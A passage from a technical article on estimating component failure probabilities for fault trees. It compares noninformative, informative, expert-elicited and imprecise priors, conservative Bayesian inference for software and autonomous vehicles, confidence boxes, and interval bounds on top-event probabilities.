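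The choice looks less unusual when compared with classical confidence limits. The standard exact interval for a Poisson count takes its lower limit from a gamma distribution with shape *k* and its upper limit from one with shape *k* + 1. The Jeffreys posterior has shape *k* + 0.5, midway between them. After one failure in 1,000 hours, the exact 95% interval is 0.00003 to 0.0056 per hour, and the Jeffreys interval is 0.0001 to 0.0047.

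Even so, the Jeffreys prior is not necessarily right in any particular case. Wilson and Fronczyk (2016), in *Bayesian Reliability*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, note that priors of this type may perform poorly in some problems. The Jeffreys prior adds the equivalent of half a failure to the record, which matters little with the 27 failures in the actuation record but considerably when only one failure has been observed. When the record contains no failures, that half failure is the entire numerator of the estimate.

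### When nothing has failed

After *n* hours without a failure, the point estimate is zero and the Jeffreys posterior is gamma(0.5, *n*). Other priors with zero hours are equally reasonable ways to express ignorance, but they give different results. The table shows the results for 1,000 failure-free hours. Those for 1,000 failure-free trials are nearly identical.

| Prior shape | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | Mean if there had been one failure |
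|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0000006 | 0.0006 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0019 | 0.0015 |
| 1 (uniform) | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 |

The means differ by a factor of ten, but one failure would have cut the difference to less than a factor of two. The median in the top row shows that an analyst who uses a shape of 0.1 assigns a 50% probability, after only 1,000 hours (six weeks) of testing, to a failure rate below one per 1.7 million hours. Few engineers would accept that conclusion from so little testing.

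Classical statistics offers a bound that needs no prior. If the failure probability is *p*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

$$p_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which gives 0.003 for 1,000 failure-free trials, the same as the 95th percentile under the uniform prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among the common noninformative priors only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with the rule. They also reject extending the rule to future data by treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of later events. Under the uniform prior, a second test as long as the first has a 6% chance of producing more than three failures.

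Winkler and colleagues conclude from such disagreements that noninformative priors are not really noninformative when nothing has failed. In their comparison of symmetric beta priors, the 95th percentile after ten failure-free trials ranges from almost zero to 0.238, depending on the prior. They add that all of these priors put half their probability on failure probabilities above 0.5, which no one believes of serious equipment. This criticism is valid, but the data quickly rule out such high values. The shape of the prior near zero is a bigger problem, because failure-free testing can never rule that region out.

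Under the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence requires three billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to accumulate those hours. One failure during that time would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours. An analyst who uses the Jeffreys prior and requires only a posterior mean of 10⁻⁹ needs 500 million failure-free hours, and lowering the prior's shape parameter to 0.1 reduces this to 100 million. The choice of prior and summary can therefore shorten the required test by a factor of thirty.

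Redundancy reduces the required testing far more. If two independent units must both fail, each needs a failure probability of only about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for their product to reach 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, each unit then needs about 95,000 failure-free hours, which eleven test rigs could accumulate in a year. This reduction depends entirely on the units failing independently, and testing them separately provides no evidence about that.

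Noninformative priors cause another problem in a fault tree because their effects add up across the leaves. Suppose a system stops if any one of its 20 parts fails, and engineers run it for 1,000 hours without a failure. An analyst who applies the Jeffreys prior to the whole system gets a mean failure rate of 0.0005 per hour. If the analyst instead applies it to each of the 20 leaves, every leaf gets 0.0005 per hour and the system gets 0.01, which is twenty times higher from the same test. Wilson and Fronczyk describe a related effect for three components in series, where uniform priors on the components imply a pessimistic prior for the system. The pessimism grows with the number of components.

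### The FAA's accident model

*Uncertainty Analysis for Event Sequence Diagrams in Aviation Safety* (Zare Noghabi and Shortle, 2016) shows how much a result can depend on the prior. The paper examines the Integrated Safety Assessment Model, which the FAA was developing to assess risk in US airspace. The model contains 35 event sequence diagrams with supporting fault trees. Each diagram starts with an initiating event, such as an engine failure on takeoff, and branches through "pivoting events" to end states, most of which are accidents.

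The data cover 208,582,368 flights between 1995 and 2013, with 579 accidents. More than two-thirds of the accidents belong to two diagrams, one for adverse weather (203) and one for conflicts on taxiways and aprons (190). Twelve diagrams have no accidents. Of roughly 170 accident end states in the model, about 125 had never occurred, so the standard calculation gave each a probability of zero.

The adverse-weather diagram has three pivoting events. The aircraft may exceed its ultimate design load and break up in flight, it may hit the ground after the crew loses control, or people on board may be injured. The probability of encountering severe weather is 4.48 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, which corresponds to about 9,300 encounters in the dataset. One encounter ended in a break-up, 202 in injuries and none in a collision with the ground.

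Zare Noghabi and Shortle gave each end state a gamma posterior and drew a million sets of probabilities from these distributions. For each set, they solved for the pivoting-event probabilities that would produce it. They measured uncertainty by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the 18 diagrams they simulated, a diagram's largest coefficient was about 3 whenever at least one of its end states had never occurred, regardless of the number of such end states or the total number of accidents.

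The formulas for the gamma distribution explain this regularity. With *k* events in *n* flights and a prior of shape *a*, the coefficient of variation is

$$CV = \frac{\sqrt{a+k}\,/\,n}{(a+k)\,/\,n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a+k}}$$

The number of flights cancels. If *k* is zero, the result is 1/√*a*, which the analyst chose before looking at any data.

The published results imply that Zare Noghabi and Shortle used a shape of 0.1. Their mean probability of losing control in adverse weather is 1.07 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Multiplied by the probability of an encounter, this gives 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight, which is 0.1 divided by the number of flights. The published coefficients fit the same value:

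| Pivoting event | Accidents | Published CV | 1/√(k + 0.1) | With the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design load exceeded | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Crew loses control | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.41 |
| Injury on board | 202 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A dataset of 208 flights would therefore have given the same coefficient of variation, 3.16, for the collision, which was never observed. Zare Noghabi and Shortle acknowledge that the posterior is sensitive to the prior when there are no observations, but leave a sensitivity analysis to future work. They also suggest using the results to decide where better data would improve the model most. The coefficient of variation is a poor guide for this. Another 208 million flights without a collision would halve both the estimated probability and its upper bound, but the coefficient would stay at 3.16 and the event would still rank near the top.

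Their broader finding, that the spread of accidents across end states matters more than the total, does not depend on the prior. With any shape, an event that has never occurred has a larger relative uncertainty than one that has. The prior determines how much larger, and how much risk the model assigns to events that have never occurred. For the roughly 125 unobserved end states, a shape of 0.1 adds the equivalent of 12 or 13 accidents over the period. The Jeffreys prior would add more than 60 and a uniform prior 125, compared with the 579 accidents that happened. This is an argument for a small shape in a model with so many branches, even though it looks overconfident for a single component.

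Shortle returned to the problem with S. Nikdel in *A framework for uncertainty assessment in event tree safety models* (2023), which Sherry and colleagues cite for their gamma(*k* + 0.5, *n*) rule. Raising the constant added to *k* from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the mean probability of every unobserved event five times as high and lowers the coefficient of variation to 1.41. The estimate therefore seems more certain, even though the evidence is the same absence of accidents.

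### Borrowing data from similar equipment

The obvious remedy is an informative prior. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) find that a prior based on data from similar equipment often gives a more accurate posterior than a noninformative prior does.

An example from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concerns how often a plant loses its connection to the electrical grid. Experience across the industry supplies a gamma(1.58, 43.96) prior, measured in years, with a mean of 0.036 losses a year. The plant in question has had one loss in 9.2 years, a rate of 0.109. The posterior is gamma(2.58, 53.16), and its mean is 0.049. This is a weighted average of the two rates:

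$$\frac{a+k}{b+t} = \frac{b}{b+t}\cdot\frac{a}{b} + \frac{t}{b+t}\cdot\frac{k}{t}$$

The prior is equivalent to 44 years of data and the plant's own record covers 9, so the prior gets 83% of the weight. That is too much if the plant has an unusually exposed power line. The 44 years reflect both how much data the industry has and how much plants differ from each other. If the prior instead counted every year at every plant as a year at this one, the local record would have almost no influence.

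Older versions of a component raise the same difficulty. One solution is to multiply both the failures and the hours in the old record by a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the previous model of the primary flight controller had failed 20 times in 40,000 hours, and combine this invented record with the new controller's single failure in 1,000 hours:

| Weight on old record | Posterior | Mean | 95th percentile |
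|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gamma(1.5, 1,000) | 0.0015 | 0.0039 |
| 0.1 | gamma(3.5, 5,000) | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |
| 1 | gamma(21.5, 41,000) | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |

Even at a tenth of its weight, the old record supplies four of every five hours in the posterior and halves the mean.

Wilson and Fronczyk apply this kind of discount to pass-or-fail tests of a guided bomb, using invented data. The bomb failed 2 of 14 current tests and 3 of 17 earlier ones. Because the earlier tests were only partly realistic, Wilson and Fronczyk count the 17 as 7. Including them lowers the mean failure probability from 0.19 to 0.18 and its standard deviation from 0.095 to 0.079. The failure rates in the two sets of tests are similar, so the earlier tests mainly add precision. More complex models can estimate the weight from the data instead of having the analyst choose it, but one or two failures on the new design provide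 little information about what the weight should be.

Discounting old evidence allows for its weakness but does not correct its bias. A lower weight widens the distribution around the old failure rate without moving that rate. If the new controller has a software fault that the old one lacked, the old record understates the new failure rate, whatever its weight. Reducing the weight limits the effect of this bias, but only an explicit allowance for the design change, of the kind the FAA asks for, would address the cause.

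When there are several related designs, a hierarchical model avoids some of this guesswork. It assumes that each variant has its own failure rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates the rates and the distribution together. Wilson and Fronczyk cite a study of the US Army's Stryker vehicles, whose variants share many parts. If the variants have similar records, the model pulls each estimate strongly towards the group average. If the records differ widely, each estimate depends mostly on that variant's own data. The method needs enough variants to estimate how much their failure rates vary. It also assumes that a new variant is typical of the family, which is questionable for a retrained neural network.

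Sometimes the only information is a generic failure rate from a handbook. Atwood and Vaurio recommend a constrained noninformative prior for data in this form. For a failure rate, this prior is a gamma distribution with the Jeffreys shape of 0.5 and the handbook value as its mean. A handbook rate of 0.001 per hour gives gamma(0.5, 500). After 1,000 failure-free hours the mean falls to 0.00033, and after one failure in 1,000 hours it remains at 0.001. The prior adds only 500 hours to the observed test time, so a moderately long test can outweigh the handbook value.

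### Priors from expert judgment

The prior for a function no one has built before has to come from people. Winkler and colleagues recommend asking an expert for the mean and one or two percentiles, then fitting a distribution to the answers. Their example is a contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue easier to see in medical scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 1.5 of every 1,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its rate of serious reactions.

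Their expert expects the new agent to have the same average risk as the old one, 0.15%, and is 95% sure that the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both answers. After 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95th percentile is 0.11%, far below the upper bound from the rule of three.

But the estimated risk has fallen by a factor of seven on very little evidence. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, a group of 167 patients would still show no reactions 78% of the time. The drop comes from the fitted prior. With a shape of 0.042, its median is less than two in a billion, so before any patient is treated it gives a 50% chance that the new agent is practically harmless. An expert who supplied a mean and a 95th percentile has not agreed to that. A prior with the same mean and a shape of 1 would give a posterior mean of 0.12%,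 more than five times as high. Its 95th percentile before the test would be 0.45% instead of the expert's 0.75%, but it would put much less probability on tiny risks.

The remedy is to show experts what their answers imply. A third question, about the median or the 5th percentile, would have exposed the problem. Wilson and Fronczyk suggest examining the prior predictive distribution, which gives the test results expected under the prior, and repeating the analysis with other reasonable priors. They also warn against giving any possible value a prior probability of zero, because no amount of data can then raise it. If an expert insists that a sensor cannot fail more than once in 10,000 hours and the prior stops there, the estimated failure rate can never exceed that limit, however many failures occur in testing.

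Experts also tend to be overconfident. Research on calibration, which compares people's stated ranges with the true values, has repeatedly found that ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time contain it much less often. For example, suppose an expert is 90% confident that a leaf's failure rate is between 0.0001 and 0.001. If we fit a lognormal distribution, for which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, the mean is 0.0004. But if this expert's 90% ranges capture the truth only half the time, a well-calibrated 90% range around the same median would run from 0.00002 to 0.005, and the mean would be 0.0014. Overconfidence therefore makes the range too narrow and the mean too low, here by a factor of more than three, because high rates raise the mean much more than low ones reduce it.

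Entering a pessimistic value for every uncertain leaf is not a reliable way to correct for this, because overestimating one probability can make a danger look less likely. Winkler and colleagues show this with the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 0.00023, and with this conservative value the probability that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With a prior based on expert advice, the mean false-positive rate was 0.00007 and the probability of disease was 5.3%.

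In a fault tree made only of AND and OR gates, raising a leaf probability can never lower the probability of the top event, so pessimistic leaf estimates give a pessimistic total, but they can distort a choice between designs. In the flight-control example, the monitoring module does more harm than good if its failure rate is above about 0.00098 per hour, a limit that depends almost entirely on the point estimate for the primary controller. Replacing that estimate with its 95th percentile raises the limit to 0.0038. An analyst who did this out of caution would approve a module with a failure rate of 0.003, which would raise the probability of losing control from 0.004 to 0.006 per hour if the primary's true rate is 0.001. Using the whole posterior for both components avoids this error. If experts cannot agree on one prior, the analyst can repeat the comparison with several.

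## Using a set of priors when no single one can be defended

An analyst can start from a whole set of priors, update each one with the same data, and report the lowest and highest results. This is more systematic than trying several priors separately, which gives answers that depend on the priors tried. The interval between the lowest and highest results moves and usually narrows as test results arrive.

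### The imprecise beta model

Peter Walley's imprecise beta model suits a leaf with pass-or-fail data and no usable prior knowledge. Two numbers describe a beta prior: its mean *t*, and the number of trials *s* that it counts for. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the posterior mean is (*k* + *st*)/(*n* + *s*). The model fixes *s* but lets *t* take every value between 0 and 1, so the posterior mean lies in the range

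$$\frac{k}{n+s} \;\le\; E[p \mid k, n] \;\le\; \frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

The imprecise Dirichlet model is the same idea for more than two possible outcomes. Before any test the interval runs from 0 to 1, a state of ignorance that no single prior can express. Afterwards, the formula works as if there had been *s* extra trials whose results nobody saw. The lower end assumes that they all passed and the upper end that they all failed. For 1,000 trials:

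| Failures | *s* | Lowest mean | Highest mean | Highest 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0047 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.0047 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 |

The data do not determine *s*. Walley favored values of 1 or 2. The Jeffreys prior has *s* = 1 and the uniform prior has *s* = 2, so the interval for *s* = 2 always contains the posterior means from both. If no failures have been observed, doubling *s* doubles the testing needed to reach a given upper bound. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to prefer a small value, so someone else should choose it before the tests begin.

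If some expert knowledge exists, the analyst can narrow the set. In *On the use of the imprecise Dirichlet model with fault trees*, Troffaes and Coolen suggest asking the expert for a range of prior means instead of allowing every *t*. This can make the result too optimistic when *s* is small. Suppose an expert puts the mean between 0.0001 and 0.01, and the analyst keeps *s* = 2. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the highest posterior mean is 0.00002, although a component that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would pass such a test 37% of the time. The most pessimistic prior in this set, Beta(0.02, 1.98), puts half its probability below 10⁻¹⁵, the same defect as in the prior for the contrast agent. With *s* = 100, the highest posterior mean would be a more believable 0.0009. Setting *s* to 1 or 2 makes sense only when *t* can range up to 1.

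### Two components under an AND gate

The set of priors covers ignorance about the failure rate, but an analyst may also be unsure how the tests were run or whether failures are independent. *Applying the imprecise Dirichlet model in cases with partial observations and dependencies* (Troffaes and Coolen, 2009) studies both problems using a fault tree with two leaves, A and B, under an AND gate whose output is C. Engineers may have tested A alone, B alone, or the pair together.

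The two flight controllers form exactly such a tree. The primary failed once in 1,000 hours and the backup once in 57, and nobody tested them together. Treat each hour as a trial and take *s* = 1. If the controllers fail independently, the bounds for the pair are the products of the bounds for the leaves:

$$\frac{1}{1001}\cdot\frac{1}{58} = 0.000017 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{2}{1001}\cdot\frac{2}{58} = 0.000069$$

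Troffaes and Coolen then drop independence and also allow for selection bias. Perhaps the engineers tested A only when B was working, or logged every joint failure as a failure of B alone. At one extreme, none of the recorded failures coincided with a failure of the other controller. At the other extreme, all of them did. The bounds become

$$0 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1+1+1}{1000+57+1} = 0.0028$$

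The upper bound is now 41 times as high, and more testing of the same kind would hardly lower it. With a hundred times as many hours and failures, the interval under independence shrinks almost to a point at 0.000018, while the wider interval still runs from 0 to 0.0019. Selection bias accounts for about half of that remaining width. Two controllers cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so with unbiased tests the upper bound would be about 0.001 even if nothing were known about the dependence between their failures.

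Joint tests, by contrast, give a useful upper bound for C but not for either controller. If the engineers run only the pair and see no joint failure in 1,000 hours, the bounds for C are 0 and 0.001, with no assumption about independence. But if the pair fails in 1% of tests, even if the controllers are independent, each might fail 10% of the time, or one might fail 1% of the time and the other always.

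Troffaes and Coolen obtained these results for one gate, and they describe extending them to trees of practical size as a major challenge.

### The worst prior that fits the assessor's beliefs

Assessors usually know something about the reliability of safety-critical software, but not enough to specify a full prior distribution. In the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor met its target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. The regulators accepted the system on a revised figure of one in 1,000, seemingly in part because anyone fairly confident of the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain.

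Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, asked when that argument holds. Their answer became conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method searches all priors consistent with those beliefs for the one that gives the worst result.

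Before any testing, an assessor who has doubt *x* that the failure probability is below *y* must allow for a probability of *x* + *y* − *xy* that the next demand fails, because the prior could put all of that doubt on a failure probability of 1. To support a failure probability of 0.001, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the true value is below 0.0001. Failure-free operation quickly lowers the worst-case probability. With 99% confidence in a claim of 0.0005, it falls from 0.0105 to 0.00057 after only 50 successful demands.

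Safety cases often need a confidence level instead. Let *X* be the unknown failure probability, and suppose the assessor believes with confidence θ that it is at most ε. The safety case needs *X* to be at most some larger value *p*, and the software has handled *n* demands without failure. If *X* = *x*, the chance of that record is (1 − *x*)ⁿ, which falls as *x* rises. The worst prior follows from two choices:

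- The share θ must lie at or below ε. Placing it exactly at ε gives the claim the least support from the test.
- The share 1 − θ can go anywhere above ε. Any part of it between ε and *p* would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all just above *p*, where a failure-free record is least surprising.

Bayes' rule then gives the lowest possible confidence in the claim:

$$P(X \le p \mid n) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

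Take θ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000. The two likelihoods are 0.741 and 0.0497, so the confidence is 0.6667/(0.6667 + 0.0050) = 0.993. The test has multiplied the odds in favor of the claim by 15, from 9 to 134. With a weaker prior belief, the same test achieves less:

| Prior confidence in 0.0001 | Worst-case confidence in 0.001 after 3,000 demands | Failure-free demands needed for 95% |
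|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | none |
| 90% | 99.3% | 830 |
| 75% | 97.8% | 2,050 |
| 50% | 93.7% | 3,270 |
| 25% | 83.2% | 4,490 |
| 10% | 62.3% | 5,710 |
| 1% | 13.1% | 8,373 |

A classical test needs 2,995 failure-free demands for 95% confidence. The "conservative" method needs fewer when the assessor's prior confidence exceeds about 56%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) finds the same pattern for self-driving cars. The classical method needs 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The conservative method needs 69 million miles with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

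The saving of 206 million miles comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying that confidence with a simple safety system that can stop the car, uses no machine learning, and can be verified by established methods. This justification is not available for a car that relies on a neural network alone.

The method also never supports a bound better than ε. However long the software runs, the worst prior keeps the favorable share at 0.0001, so confidence in 0.00005 stays at zero. Bishop and colleagues concede that this misrepresents most experts, who would eventually believe in a lower figure. One remedy is to assign a probability to the software having no faults. If the assessor with 99% confidence in 0.0005 gives a 50% chance of no faults, the worst-case failure probability after 1,000 successful demands is 0.00019 instead of 0.00050. This belief may be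 reasonable for a short, formally verified program, but it is much harder to justify for a neural network.

### What one failure does

If one of the 3,000 demands had failed, a different prior would be the worst case, and the worst-case confidence would be zero. The assessor said only that *X* is probably at most 0.0001. This allows a prior under which good software practically never fails, so any failure shows that the software is bad.

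To avoid this, the assessor has to add a floor, the lowest value the failure probability can take. With a floor of one in a million, the confidence after one failure in 3,000 demands is 15%, and with a floor of one in 100,000 it is 64%. With the one-in-a-million floor, reaching 95% takes about 7,660 demands in total instead of 830. The result after a failure therefore depends heavily on the floor, but few assessors will have thought hard about whether their software's failure probability could be below one in a million.

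Software also changes between tests. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, enough for the claim above, and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. That is more than the original version needed, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the original met the safety target but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. For a frequently retrained component, confidence that each update is no worse may matter more than accumulated mileage.

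The worst-case prior for one question can be too optimistic for another. In the example with 3,000 demands, the prior that maximizes the expected failure probability puts the doubtful 10% of its probability at about 0.00045. Reusing this prior to calculate confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001 would give 100%, because all of the prior's probability lies below that value, but the correct worst case is 99.3%.

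### Neural networks and recent work

The use of conservative Bayesian inference for neural networks goes back to *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020). In this framework, evidence from building, training and verifying the network supplies the partial prior beliefs, and failure data from operation then update them. Zhao and colleagues reject uniform and Jeffreys priors for this purpose because both add assumptions that the evidence does not support.

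The framework divides a network's error into three parts. The first comes from imperfect training and the second from the limits of the chosen architecture. The third, the Bayes error, remains even for the best possible classifier, for example because people disagree about what an image shows. Good engineering can reduce only the first two. Even a network that eliminates both still fails at the Bayes error rate, so if that rate is above 0.0001 for some task, no amount of verification can justify confidence in a failure rate of 0.0001. Turning verification results into a level of confidence such as 90% is a harder problem, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work in their road-testing study.

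In the most recent application, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Suppose the log records one failure but not which kind. Counting it simply as a failure and finding the worst prior for the total failure rate may not be cautious, even if the assessor intends it to be.

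That can be far too optimistic. If the log had shown a missed danger, the assessor would have to consider a prior under which a good monitor occasionally raises false alarms but never misses a danger. Under this prior, one missed danger proves that the monitor is not good, and no amount of later success can restore confidence. If the assessor can justify a separate floor for each kind of failure, confidence can recover, but slowly. With floors of 10⁻¹⁵, a monitor that fails after about 9 × 10¹¹ successes needs roughly 10¹³ more, a thousand times the number from the cruder analysis. When the log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the bound for every possible split between them and taking the lowest.

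They also test the assumption that successive decisions are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about it, the worst-case confidence rises at first during a failure-free run but eventually falls towards zero, because a long run without failures might only mean that the car has met easy conditions.

### Confidence boxes

A confidence box gives similar bounds without any prior. It uses the two distributions behind the standard exact confidence interval. For *k* failures in *n* trials, these are Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1) for the lower limit and Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*) for the upper limit. The analyst can read an interval at any confidence level from the pair.

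Across many components, 95% intervals from confidence boxes contain the true failure probability at least 95% of the time. This does not give a 95% probability for any particular component, and the method cannot take account of a good record on an earlier model. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, confidence boxes can be used in further calculations. Ferson, Balch and colleagues show in *Computing with Confidence* (2013) that results computed from them by standard methods for bounded distributions are also valid confidence statements.

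The web page *consonant c boxes* points out that this box has the same form as the imprecise beta model with *s* = 1 but a different interpretation. The shared form is probably the best argument for choosing *s* = 1, because an engineer who distrusts priors would then report the same bounds as one who accepts them.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Such bounds are sometimes narrow enough to settle a decision even with little data, though they are often too wide. The redundant flight-control design is worthwhile only if the monitoring module fails less often than the primary controller. With *s* = 2, the module's lowest mean failure probability is 3/202, or 0.0149, and the primary controller's highest is 3/1002, or 0.0030. The simple design is therefore preferable under every prior in the set, and *s* would have to reach about 14 before that changed.

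When the objective is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the interval after a failure-free test of any practical length runs from zero to far above the objective, so it neither confirms nor rules out compliance. A single prior would give a definite number, but only by adding information that the test did not supply.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much a prior's shape can reduce the testing required. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. They then keep only how much probability this prior puts below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The worst prior that matches those three amounts requires 46,861 failure-free demands for the same result. The uniform prior's shape, which nobody had argued for, had therefore removed about nine-tenths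 of the required testing. The example is extreme because a uniform prior puts 99.99% of its probability above 10⁻⁴, and an assessor with real grounds for confidence would face a much smaller increase.

Salako and Muhammad call it misguided to dismiss a worst-case result of zero as too conservative, because the result shows what the stated beliefs and the data do not rule out. That is true, but people often know more than they have stated. The assessor whose confidence fell to zero after one failure may have had good reasons for a floor and never been asked for one. A wide bound is therefore a reason to check whether existing evidence rules out the prior that produced it. If none does, the assessor can use that prior to choose the next tests. For the two flight controllers, the worst case is that they always fail together, and only running them together can rule that out.

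## Bounding leaves with intervals and setting risk budgets

Updating a set of priors requires test results, but early in a design there may be only a range of failure probabilities that an expert or supplier is willing to state. Interval analysis uses these ranges directly to calculate a range for the top event's probability. *Uncertainty handling in quantitative BDD-based fault-tree analysis by interval computation* (Jacob, Dubois and Cardoso, 2011) dates the method to the 1950s and 1960s, when mathematicians used it to bound rounding and measurement errors.

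In the version that Sherry and colleagues propose for early design, every node of the tree has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. Equal bounds mean the analyst knows the probability exactly, and [0, 1] means the analyst knows nothing about it. The analyst can calculate up the tree to find the range for the top event, or down the tree to turn a limit on the top event into a risk budget for a leaf that has no estimate yet.

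### Carrying bounds up the tree

If the inputs to a gate are independent, and input *i* has the lower bound *lᵢ* and the upper bound *uᵢ*, the output ranges are

$$\text{AND: } \left[\prod l_i,\; \prod u_i\right] \qquad\qquad \text{OR: } \left[1-\prod(1-l_i),\; 1-\prod(1-u_i)\right]$$

In an example from the George Mason slides, an AND gate has three inputs. B has a probability of 0.4, C has a probability of 0.1, and A could have any probability. The output probability is between 0 and 0.04, so the gate limits the risk even though A is unknown. With an OR gate, a single unknown input raises the upper bound to 1.

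The flight-control tree has both situations. If the backup controller is unknown and the other leaves keep their point estimates, the probability of losing control is between 0.0180 and 0.0189 per hour. If the monitoring module is the unknown leaf, the range is 0.0030 to 1. An engineer with time to test only one of them should test the module.

If the analyst instead uses the 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges from the gamma posteriors as intervals for all four leaves, the calculated top-event probability ranges from 0.0076 to 0.039. Each leaf has a 10% chance of being outside its range, so the chance that all four are inside their ranges is 66% if the errors are independent. The top-event probability may still be within its bounds when a leaf is outside its range, but interval analysis doesn't quantify how likely that is.

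These calculations use only the ends of each range, and Jacob and colleagues show when that is enough. Let *p* be the probability of one leaf. Write *P₁* for the probability of the top event when that leaf has definitely failed, and *P₀* for its probability when the leaf definitely works. Then

$$P_{\text{top}} = P_0 + p\,(P_1 - P_0)$$

This is a straight line in *p*, so its extremes are at the ends of the leaf's range. In a tree made only of AND and OR gates, an extra failure never prevents the top event, so *P₁* is at least *P₀* and the line never slopes downwards. Because this holds for every leaf, setting all leaves to their lower bounds gives the lowest top-event probability, and setting them all to their upper bounds gives the highest. Two calculations are therefore enough for a tree of any size. The Durham University thesis *Interval reliability inference for multi-component systems*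 notes that imprecise methods generally require an optimization to find such bounds. These fault trees are easier to bound because they are monotone.

The shortcut fails if the tree contains negation, meaning that the top event can depend on something *not* happening. Jacob and colleagues give two common reasons for this. A model may include operating modes as well as failures, or two failures may exclude each other, as when a valve cannot stick open and closed at once. Take a top event that occurs when exactly one of A and B fails, with A between 0.3 and 0.8 and B between 0.4 and 0.6:

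| | B = 0.4 | B = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| A = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The true range is 0.44 to 0.56, but an analyst who tried only the two lower bounds and then the two upper bounds would get 0.44 to 0.46. For leaves that appear both with and without negation, the analyst must check every combination of bounds, and 20 such leaves have about a million combinations. Jacob and colleagues wrote a program that sorts the leaves first, so that it tries both bounds only where necessary.

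### Leaves that appear more than once

Interval arithmetic, which replaces every addition and multiplication with its interval version, can give too wide a range when a variable appears more than once. If *x* is between 0 and 1, the expression *x* + (1 − *x*) always equals 1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0 to 2 because it allows the two appearances of *x* to take different values.

The usual formula for an OR gate with two inputs, *a* + *b* − *ab*, has this problem. With the ranges above for A and B, it gives 0.22 to 1.28, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The equivalent formula 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) uses each input only once and gives the correct range, 0.58 to 0.92. The gate equations in the George Mason SysML model use the first form, which is correct for single numbers, but an engineer who replaced them with intervals would get ranges that are too wide.

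Repeating a leaf in the tree itself is more dangerous, because the result can then be too low. Suppose two flight controllers rely on one sensor that fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.002 per hour. Each controller is lost if it fails itself or if the sensor fails. An analyst working gate by gate would put the probability of losing both controllers between 0.000037 and 0.000058. But a sensor failure alone disables both, so the true range is 0.00102 to 0.00202. The two ranges don't overlap, and an analyst might trust the wrong one because it is narrow.

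A binary decision diagram avoids this error. It takes the leaves one at a time and branches on whether each has failed, so a shared leaf has the same state everywhere on a path. The probability of the top event is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that lead to it. Some of these include a leaf's failure probability *p* and others include 1 − *p*, so interval arithmetic on the diagram again makes the range too wide. Calculating with ordinary numbers, using one end of each leaf's range at a time, prevents this.

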